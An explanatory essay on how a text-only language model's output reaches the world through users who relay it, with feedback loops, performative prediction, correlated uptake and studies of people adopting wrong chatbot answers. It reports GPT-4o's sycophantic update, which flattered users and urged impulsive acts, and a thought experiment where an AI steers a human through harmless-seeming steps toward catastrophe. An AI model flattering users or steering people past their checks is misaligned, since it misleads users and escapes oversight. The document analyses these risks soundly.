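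Copilot can search the web, so it was not strictly confined to a chat, but it could not send anything to the council. Police staff put its claim into a report, where the false match would have misled the panel just as much in an officer's own words.

### How much text comes from models

People noticed these cases because the text contained something false. Most model-written text probably contains nothing false, or nothing that anyone notices, so researchers have to estimate how much of it there is from its writing style.

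Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, a paper from 2025. Models use some words more often than people do. The researchers treated each collection of documents as a mixture:

word frequencies in the collection = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × model frequencies

They then found the best-fitting α, the estimated share of text that a model had written or edited. By late 2024, the estimated share was about 18% for consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, up to 24% for corporate press releases and nearly 14% for United Nations press releases. In tests on mixtures of known composition, the method was off by at most a few percentage points.

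The method cannot identify which documents came from a model. It can miss text that people have edited heavily, so the true shares may be higher. The figure for complaints is the most relevant to people relaying a model's text, because the regulator forwards complaints to the companies concerned and expects a response, and its staff may see similar wording from many people.

In another 2025 paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues ran a commercial detector called Pangram on each of 186,000 newspaper articles from that summer and found that about 9% were partly or fully AI-generated. They checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found disclosures of AI use in only five.

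Such a figure depends heavily on the detector's errors. If a detector catches a share d of AI text and wrongly flags a share f of human text, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and flags 9% of all articles. If it wrongly flags 1% of human articles, the true share of AI articles is also about 9%, but if it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is only 4.7%. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. It caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. With that tool, a flagged share of 9% would be consistent with no AI text.

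Detectors have improved much since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, also from 2025, and found that Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. Short texts are harder to classify, and a message to a landlord or a former partner is usually short. Researchers also rarely have access to private messages, so the estimates cover press releases and newspapers much better than the letters and messages individual users send.

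## Results that users report back

Once a letter or message leaves the chat, the model that wrote it has no access to it. The model gets information about what happened only if the user comes back and types it in, as people do when they return for help with the next message to a partner.

A user who reports results back is a sensor as well as an actuator. A sensor turns something in the world into a signal, as the thermometer in a thermostat does. When the tenant writes that her radiator is still cold at the top, she gives the model a reading it cannot get in any other way. Its next answer can depend on that reading, which makes the exchange a closed loop.

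Error messages are usually the most reliable reports, because the computer generates them and the user can paste them word for word. A photograph of a valve may show details that the tenant wouldn't know to mention. A pressure reading is short and exact, but it only helps if she reads the right dial. "It didn't work" doesn't identify which step failed. In the Oxford-led medical trial, people often left out symptoms that the model needed, and a tenant could easily leave out details about a boiler fault.

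### A second attempt at each step

With an uptake of 0.75 and a fidelity of 0.9 per step, a 20-step instruction succeeded with probability 0.09. Now suppose that the user can report each failed step and retry it once, and that the second attempt also works with probability 0.9. A step then fails only if both attempts fail:

fidelity per step = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

probability of success = 0.75 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.61

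She would expect to report about two failures, so two short messages make success almost seven times as likely. A second retry would raise the probability only to 0.74, and no number of retries can raise it above the uptake of 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the user notices each failure, can reverse it and reports it accurately. Someone who swaps two wires in a socket may see the lamp light up and think the job is done. A cook who puts too much salt in a cake mix can't take it out. And a user who wrongly believes she completed step 6 will report a problem with step 7.

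Suppose the user notices 80% of failures, can reverse 80% of those, and accurately reports 80% of the ones she can reverse. Only about half of failures (0.8³ = 0.51) then get a proper second attempt. Fidelity per step rises to just 0.946, and the whole instruction succeeds with probability 0.25.

The second attempt may also be more or less likely to work than the first. If the tenant has the wrong key for the valve, trying again won't help. If the first instruction didn't suit her type of radiator, a report lets the model replace it with a better one. But if her hand slipped, she can try again without telling the model. Some of the improvement from 0.09 to 0.61 therefore comes from trying again, and feedback matters most when the instruction has to change.

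### Scientists who return the data

Laboratory projects provide some of the clearest records of such loops because scientists write down what they did and measured. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria to get more correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Trained scientists carried out the changes and returned the results, whereas the 2025 laboratory trial used novices.

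GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one part of the procedure over five rounds, with eight to ten in each round. The scientists compared each version with the usual method and put the best results into the next prompt. GPT-5 proposed 13 versions of the other part in a single round, and the scientists kept the best. Together, the two winning changes produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original procedure.

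That figure is weak evidence for the value of feedback. On its own, the change from the five-round loop improved the result 2.6-fold, while the change from the single round improved it 36-fold, so most of the gain came from the round in which GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from.

The loop's winning version came from the fifth round, as one would expect if feedback helped. But in a separate test, the best version from the first round gave a 2.39-fold improvement, so the other four rounds may have added little. OpenAI reports no comparison in which GPT-5 proposed 44 versions without seeing any results.

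The measurements were also noisy. The scientists tested each version only once during the screening rounds, and when they retested the top eight, many performed worse. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" effect, in which one strong outlier could carry a family of similar versions into later rounds. Passing on only the best results makes this worse, because the best of many single measurements are often the ones most inflated by chance.

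The scientists and OpenAI's staff chose the procedure and the goal, ruled out one kind of material in the prompt, and postponed versions that needed supplies the laboratory didn't have. OpenAI nevertheless says the only human intervention was to carry out the procedures and upload the data. The scientists' manual skill also mattered. When a robot repeated the test of the best first-round version, the relative improvement was similar (2.13-fold), but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

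### Robin's two rounds

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, goes beyond chat by searching the scientific literature and analysing data with its own tools, but it still depends on people for anything physical. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested testing whether existing drugs help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and ranked 30 candidates.

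The researchers tested five candidates in the first round and ten in the second. After the first round, they also ran an experiment that Robin had proposed on how the most promising drug changed gene activity. The feedback seems to have made a difference. The most promising drug in the first round was a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks a particular enzyme. The second list included another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma, and it performed better than the first.

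Robin's analysis of the data put the effect at 7.5 times the level in the control samples, while a human analysis put it at 1.75 times. Both found an improvement, but a difference that large could change which drug to test next. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the researchers want further validation before anyone considers ripasudil a viable treatment for the disease.

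FutureHouse's announcement describes a smaller role for people than the paper does. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that Robin chose the experiments and analysed the data autonomously, while people did the physical work. But in the paper, researchers also picked the top five candidates from the ranking, replaced a material Robin proposed with one they could get, turned its outlines into working procedures, and told it what kind of analysis to run. The two accounts also differ on the size of the first round, which the announcement puts at ten drugs.

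Even an accurate report helps only if the model interprets it correctly. OpenAI's LabWorkBench benchmark measures how well models link changes in real laboratory procedures to their results. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and GPT-Rosalind, a model for scientific work, scored 63.2%.

In another project, a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks carried out GPT-5's experiments, and people did little beyond preparing, loading and unloading, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had to add automatic checks to reject "paper experiments" that looked plausible in text but that the machines could not perform. The scientists at Red Queen Bio and FutureHouse had dealt with such problems themselves, by postponing a test or swapping a material.

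### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its employees who weren't robotics experts into two teams and gave each team a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

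Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect after reading incorrect claims online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

People didn't always make good use of what they observed. The team with Claude had almost worked out how to track the robot's position, but the coordinates on their plot were flipped. They tried a completely different method instead of flipping the coordinates back, and returned to fix the original only after the new method failed.

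The same team told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off just in time. Claude had written most of the program, but the error was in the team's arithmetic. If nobody had been close enough to catch the robot, the team might have reported the problem to Claude only after a collision.

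The results are a rough indication at best, because the experiment had only two teams, lasted one day and involved participants who used Claude every day at work. It also compared having Claude with not having it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from feedback.

In a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) removed most of the human role. They connected a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, directly to the robot as a coding agent, and a researcher only entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. For the four tasks that both teams had finished, the model took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Much of the difference is probably due to the better model, but an agent also gets error messages without waiting for someone to type or paste them.

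Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball, and the teams' own programs had failed at it too. People using a handheld controller could do it after some practice, because they saw at once when the ball rolled off course and adjusted their next movement. Ilie and colleagues call this a closed loop "at which people excel".

### One harmless experiment after another

A thought experiment from an online forum takes the laboratory loop to an extreme. Someone asks a very powerful text-only AI system how to make a perfect battery. The system replies that it doesn't know enough about the world and asks for its own equipment. He refuses but offers to do the experiments himself. For a few rounds, he carefully checks the system's instructions, finds nothing unsafe, carries them out and returns for more, and then the world ends.

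The story leaves out how the world ends, so it is not evidence that anything like this would happen. One forum member objected that a system that aimed only to produce its best answer within a week would have no reason to ask for more, and would give him a poor or expensive design instead.

Still, the story raises the question of whether checking every step is enough. It can be if each step carries a small, independent risk. For example, if each of 20 experiments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, a careful person can calculate from the individual steps that the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

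Checking each instruction separately doesn't work when the danger comes from combining them. Pouring either of two cleaning products into an empty bucket may be harmless, but pouring in both can produce a toxic gas.

A user can catch this problem by checking the second instruction against what is already in the bucket. Step-by-step checking can work if each check takes account of everything done so far, and in a single chat the user can still read the earlier instructions. However, the person checking has to know enough chemistry to recognise the danger.

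A harder case would be a series of experiments that are harmless even in combination but whose results let the model design something dangerous. Checking the experiments for physical hazards would not reveal this. The user would still have to build the design before it could do any harm, which gives him another chance to check it, but checking helps little if he can't understand what he is building.

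OpenAI and Red Queen Bio chose a benign biological system and a narrow task, which limited in advance what any series of proposals could lead to.

### The slower loop through training

Within a chat, a user's report can change the next answer in seconds. People's responses can also change later models, because developers train them on ratings of earlier answers and on published text, some of it written by models. Even a user who reports nothing can contribute. If she posts a complaint that a chatbot wrote for her online, it may end up in a future model's training data.

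Researchers study such loops as performative prediction, which is prediction that changes what it predicts. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues defined it for machine learning in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), by two of those colleagues, gives everyday examples. When a video site predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. When a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

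Let ŷ be a published prediction and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows from publishing it. The prediction comes true if

ŷ = R(ŷ)

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts would always invalidate themselves because people react to them. Economists showed in 1954 that a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose that traffic on a road, as a share of its capacity, is 0.8 − 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers and leads to traffic of 0.7, but a forecast of 0.53 leads to traffic of about 0.53.

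With machine learning, the process repeats. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two alternating steps, in which developers fit a model to data and the use of that model then changes the data. In symbols, each new model is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the current model and D(θₜ) is the data people produce while it is in use. A model is stable if retraining on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, β measures how strongly training responds to that shift, and γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. If it is above 1, retraining may never converge.

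A model can be stable or accurate and still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such models produce never count against them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they affect people, but finds that they are often undesirable.

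A model's predictions can become more accurate through what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, in which the model fits people's behaviour better, or steering, in which people's behaviour becomes easier to predict. Steering can happen without anyone intending it. If many tenants adopted a chatbot's phrasing, a later model would predict their letters better even if it had learnt nothing more about housing.

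There is good evidence that predictions change outcomes in some fields. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites the American property site Zillow, whose house-price estimates affect sale prices. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point to studies in medicine, education and online search. The early theory assumed that predictions influence outcomes only weakly and gradually, an assumption they call "patently false in practice". For example, when doctors treat every patient above a fixed risk score, outcomes change abruptly at that score.

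There is much less evidence for language models. Farina and Perdomo include language modelling among the fields with such loops but don't measure it. The estimates of model-written text in newspapers and press releases support the first half of the loop, since later training data probably include some of that text. The estimates don't show how much that text changes the resulting models, which depends partly on which texts and ratings developers choose to use. The retraining theorem doesn't show this either, because it assumes that the error has a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks.

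## Many people acting on the same model's answers

When a developer replaces a model with a retrained one, everyone who uses it starts getting the new model's answers. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

That figure includes people who use ChatGPT's agents, so it overstates the audience for a model confined to chat. It also covers several models, but only about 100 million people pay, and the rest mostly get OpenAI's default model. In August, Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for everyone on the Free and Go plans within the week. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant also have about a billion users each, though TVN24's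 *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that those companies count monthly users, while OpenAI counts weekly users.

Few ChatGPT users ask the same question at the same time, but if one in 100,000 asks a particular question in a given week, 12,000 people get an answer to it.

### Anyone, someone in particular, or a crowd

When many people read a model's answers, what its text can bring about depends on how many of them have to act and whether it matters who they are. A broken street light gets fixed if any one resident reports it. Only the landlord can approve a new boiler. A pharmacy runs out of a cold remedy only if many customers buy it in the same week.

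Suppose 10,000 people get an answer, and each acts on it with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

The probability that one named person acts is still 0.001, and the probability that three named people all act is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But the probability that at least three of the 10,000 act is 0.997. A large audience makes it almost certain that somebody will act, without making any particular person more likely to.

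The model's contribution can also seem larger than it is when the outcome is nearly certain. If each person would have reported the street light with probability 0.0005 without the model, the probability that somebody would have reported it is already 0.993. The model doubles the expected number of reports, from five to ten, but raises the chance that the council hears about the light by less than one percentage point.

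### When users' decisions depend on each other

Users of the same model don't act fully independently, because their answers come from the same source. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10 chance of recommending a certain remedy. If it does, each user buys the remedy with probability 0.01, and if it doesn't, nobody buys it. Before anyone has seen the answer, each user's chance of buying is still 0.001, but the other probabilities change considerably. The last column below shows the extreme case, in which either all 10,000 people act or none do.

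| Outcome among 10,000 users | Independent | Shared recommendation | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one acts | 0.99995 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| One named person acts | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Three named people all act | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| At least 100 act | Effectively 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Dependence makes it less likely that anyone acts, because 10,000 people with the same answer no longer amount to 10,000 separate attempts. It also makes it far more likely that many people will act. The expected number of buyers is ten in every column, but with a shared recommendation the chance of at least 100 buyers is 1 in 20.

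Very little dependence between users is enough for this. In the middle column, the correlation between any two users is only about 0.009, too small to notice by comparing two people, but across all 10,000 users it raises the standard deviation of the number of buyers from about 3 to about 30.

The correlation comes from uncertainty about what the model will recommend. Once the pharmacist knows that it recommends the remedy, people's decisions are independent again, and he can expect about 100 buyers, give or take ten.

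Correlated uptake means that many people act in the same way because one model gave them similar answers. This happens because every conversation with a model uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. People who consult the same model may therefore all get the same mistake, whereas different plumbers give different advice and their mistakes partly cancel out. Users can also act alike for reasons unrelated to the model, as when thousands of tenants adjust their radiators on the same evening because of a cold snap.

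A small change in a model's weights can change what many people do. If 12 million people a week asked a chatbot about back pain and 10% of them tried the first stretch it suggested, an update that raised that share to 10.1% would lead another 12,000 people a week to try the stretch. A developer would struggle to detect this change in advance because, by the usual rule for sizing experiments, a test would need about 1.4 million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of finding it.

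### How similar the answers are

The size of this effect depends partly on how much a model's answers vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 open-ended questions from real chats and asked a range of models each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely pairs of answers matched, with 1 as the closest possible match.

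In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore give a user less of a second opinion than she expects.

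These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that those pairs mostly answered different questions. Almost any two sensible replies to the same question would therefore look similar by comparison.

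Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. The answers therefore seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

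Nobody knows whether people would repeat themselves less, because neither study has a set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The share of answers with the same main idea is more informative about correlated uptake than a similarity score, because people act on the idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected from 43 other models. Time was one of the least varied topics, though. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the classifiable answers.

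That share fell to about 35% when the prompt asked for startling imagery or for something most models wouldn't write. Fewer of the answers to those prompts could be classified, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Still, the result suggests that people who word their requests differently will get somewhat more varied answers than people who all use the same wording.

Neither study tested practical advice. Models probably agree more about practical questions, such as how to bleed a radiator, than about what to compare time to. Users want this agreement when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, many people can receive the same error, as with the invented package names that came up every time researchers repeated a prompt.

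### An update for 500 million people

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o changed a great many answers at once by making the model sycophantic (overly flattering and agreeable). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all.

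The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every chat. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked like an improvement had combined badly. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so ratings from some users helped change the answers everyone received. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signals weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

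The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. People liked the answers, which was what OpenAI was measuring, so a larger trial might not have helped.

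The episode is good evidence that the model's answers shifted together, but OpenAI published no figures on what users did during those days, so it doesn't show how far their actions shifted together. Some of the answers also urged people to act, which makes the episode a borderline case between help and persuasion.

Because the fault had one source, OpenAI could correct it for everyone within about a day, which nobody could do for bad advice from thousands of separate advisers. But restoring the old model couldn't undo what users had already done, such as sending an email.

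### The same reporters' inboxes

In 2025 Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, said that ChatGPT kept telling people to contact her. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that these users were in psychological distress or absorbed in conspiracy theories, and that the chatbot described her as "empathetic" and "grounded". WBUR (2025), which interviewed Hill that September, said that journalists and experts were hearing from people whom chatbots had convinced that their world wasn't real.

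In October 2026, Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, got an email from a man in Russia who had lost 13 years of photographs when Instagram banned his account. The email read like AI writing, so Koebler asked the man whether ChatGPT had referred him, and the man shared the conversation. The man had asked ChatGPT how to get his account back and then whether he could email Meta, Instagram's owner. ChatGPT told him that this probably wasn't possible and recommended contacting journalists instead. It listed several news outlets, gave him Koebler's email address, and wrote the message in English, although the chat was in Russian.

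By then, Koebler and his colleagues had spent about two weeks asking people with similar problems how they had found the site. Everyone who answered said a chatbot had recommended it, and in many cases the chatbot had also written the email. The site had received dozens of such requests in recent months, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*. One person, whose iPhone had stopped connecting to the Verizon network, wrote to several newsrooms. Another complained about an unreliable ChatGPT assistant called Captain NORBERTA and attached three PDFs, including a press release.

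In these cases, any of many users can deliver the model's text to a particular person, but only that person can act on it. Koebler didn't have to use ChatGPT to receive its text, because any user with a locked account could send it to him. If 10,000 people get his address and each writes to him with probability 0.001, he can expect about ten emails and is almost certain to get at least one. Relay can therefore reach a particular person far more reliably than it can make him do anything, though Koebler did write an article about the emails.

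ChatGPT may have sent these users to Hill and Koebler because both publish under their own names about the problems these users had. A model that looks for a suitable reporter for each user separately will often choose the same few people. This is a likelier explanation than ChatGPT aiming to fill anyone's inbox, which nothing in these reports shows.

The numbers are anecdotal. Hill's account gives no count, the figure of "dozens" is rough, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users received the suggestion and ignored it. When Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT about three similar problems, including a locked Instagram account, it never mentioned a journalist. This is weak evidence that the behaviour was rare or that OpenAI had fixed it, because the man in Russia got the suggestion only after several exchanges about Instagram's review process.

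The advice may have been reasonable for him, since a reporter's question can sometimes get a company to look at a case again. But a reporter can follow up on only a few of these requests, so each additional email makes the advice less useful to everyone else who receives it.

### Why the effects don't simply add up

A model can't allow within a chat for other people acting on the same answer, because one conversation contains no information about the others. It can give the same answer in separate chats, but it can't divide a job among the users or have them take turns. If ten guests ask the same chatbot what to bring to a picnic, several may bring the same salad while nobody brings plates.

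Differences between users also weaken the correlation. Users describe their problems in different words and languages, and some pay for a different model. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add more personalisation and let people choose from several default personalities, which should make answers less uniform. Even people who get the same answer don't all do the same thing, as the Korean pension experiment showed.

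Recipients may also start to recognise the messages. In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) noticed a sharp rise in promotional emails that all seemed to come from one kind of prompt, which tells an AI system to find 500 people and write each a customised message. Sloan recognised the pattern even though every email made a point of connecting the project to its recipient. Tool-using agents appear to have sent those emails themselves, but recipients could likewise learn to spot messages that people copy from a chat.

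Once recipients notice the pattern, they can make the same text less effective for later senders. The Library of Virginia, which has received requests for sources that don't exist, plans to ask researchers to check their references first and to say whether any came from AI. In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, a library representative says staff will probably also have to limit the time they spend verifying information. That limit would also affect a researcher who has never used a chatbot and is looking for a real but obscure journal.

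## Whether confinement to text keeps a model's effects small

The librarians in Virginia spend working hours on references that don't exist, although no chat-confined model can write to them. This is a real effect but a modest one, and many people expect all the effects of a text-only model to be modest. The argument for that expectation has four premises:

- The model only writes.
- Nothing happens unless a person chooses to act on what it wrote.
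- People notice output that would do harm and refuse to act on it.
- A system without general competence cannot steer outcomes through people.

If all of this is true, the effects should be small. But "small" could mean either that the effects add up to little or that people stay in charge of them. An effect can be large even while people stay in charge. For example, a misprint in a popular cookbook can spoil thousands of dinners without giving the printer any control over the kitchens.

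A text-only model only writes, by definition, but that doesn't determine what people do with the text. The argument that its effects are small therefore depends on the claims about choice, noticing and competence.

### A free choice in the middle

The user's choice matters a great deal for blame. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people usually stop tracing a harm back once they reach someone's free, deliberate and informed act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them. Most people would say the second man burned down the forest.

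But without the cigarette, there would have been no fire for anyone else to make worse. The possible effects of a dropped cigarette therefore include forests that burn because someone else made the fire worse.

Suppose 1,000 gardeners ask a chatbot how much weedkiller to mix, it names a dose ten times too strong, and 200 of them spray it. All 200 chose to do so, and a court might blame them, the chatbot's developer or both, but 200 lawns die whatever the court decides. A calculation of the chatbot's effect already accounts for the gardeners' decisions by counting only those who sprayed, and assigning blame doesn't change the result.

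Hart and Honoré's principle also applies clearly only to informed choices. A gardener who doesn't know that the dose is wrong hasn't made an informed choice, so his act doesn't clearly break the chain. Someone who asks for a script to delete a colleague's files, and knows what it will do, breaks it much more clearly. The principle therefore gives the developer the strongest defence when a user misuses the model on purpose, and the weakest when the user trusts a wrong answer. Ordinary people may not assign blame this way. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), a study of dishonesty, cites earlier work in which people blamed AI systems as well as humans for bad outcomes.

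A free choice can still make harm rarer, if people use it to refuse.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people catch a chatbot's mistakes. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

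In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

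Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved, including puzzles where they never opened the chatbot.

| Experiment and group | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
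| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how much damage the wrong answers did, because many people would have got those puzzles wrong anyway. In the first experiment, a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points. If that whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where people adopted a wrong answer, they would have found the right one alone.

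Participants also had some reason to follow the chatbot. It was right about half the time, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly better than people managed alone. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Someone who adopted a wrong answer may still have thought about it, since a person can check a tempting answer and make the same error.

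More troublingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

Time pressure made little difference in a second experiment, with 485 people. Participants who had 30 seconds for each puzzle adopted 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, and those with no time limit adopted 74.6%.

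Combining rewards with feedback helped more. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. This was a large improvement, but they still adopted most of the wrong answers, even though the feedback could show them that the chatbot made mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. People given both also scored higher when they worked without the chatbot, so its wrong answers still lowered the rewarded group's scores by nearly 19 points.

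Some people were easier to mislead than others. In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more adopted more wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test adopted fewer. In the second, trust again predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but the intelligence score did not.

The wrong answers to these puzzles were harmless. The puzzles test whether people notice an error, so they bear on only part of the argument, because a person who misses a trick question might still balk at something cruel or dangerous. Experiments on moral advice come closer to testing that reaction. Akbulut and colleagues describe one by Landes and colleagues (2026), which varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad.

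*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports that advice from ChatGPT influenced participants' judgments about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, even when the advice included no argument.

These results are compatible if a bad reason puts people off more than no reason does, since a reader can see that an argument fails but has nothing to object to in a bare recommendation. If so, the resistance that Landes and colleagues found may not help much against a fluent model, whose mistakes usually come with plausible reasons, as they did in the puzzles.

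Telling people that advice came from an AI system doesn't seem to weaken its effect. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, people who knew that an AI system had written the advice followed it about as often as advice from a human. Some of that advice encouraged dishonesty and could give people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do, so the experiment is close to a test of persuasion.

Even weak checking adds up over a long plan. Suppose an outcome requires ten wrong instructions in a row, and the user rejects each one with probability 0.202, as in the first experiment. All ten get through with probability

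0.798¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

At the rejection rate of the rewarded group, the probability that a user accepts all ten is 0.577¹⁰, or about 0.004. Both figures are probably too low, because some users are very trusting and may accept every one. Still, people's checking seems to protect much better against a long series of mistakes than against a single plausible one. It also protects an individual better than a large group, since 0.4% of 10,000 users is still 40 people.

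### Reach and steering

A system can steer outcomes through people without general competence, at least in a narrow setting where a person carries out every move and the system gets an exact report of each reply. AlphaGo could only play Go, yet it won a match with Aja Huang placing its stones on the board.

A model can have wider effects than its intelligence alone would allow, because people who act on its text can supply what it lacks. Scientists at Red Queen Bio used their own lab skills to turn GPT-5's proposals into experiments, and people who heard a chatbot's muddled replies from a human speaker worked to make sense of them. Even something with no competence can have effects if people act on it. A coin toss determines which football team kicks off because both captains accept the result.

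Steering toward a particular outcome is harder than having some effect, because a model with little competence may not find the text that would bring that outcome about. Suppose a user would carry out whichever of 1,024 procedures the model suggests with probability 0.9, and each procedure leads to a different result. A model that can't tell which procedure leads to which result, and picks one at random, will have some effect nine times out of ten, but it will bring about any particular result with probability 0.9/1,024, less than one in a thousand.

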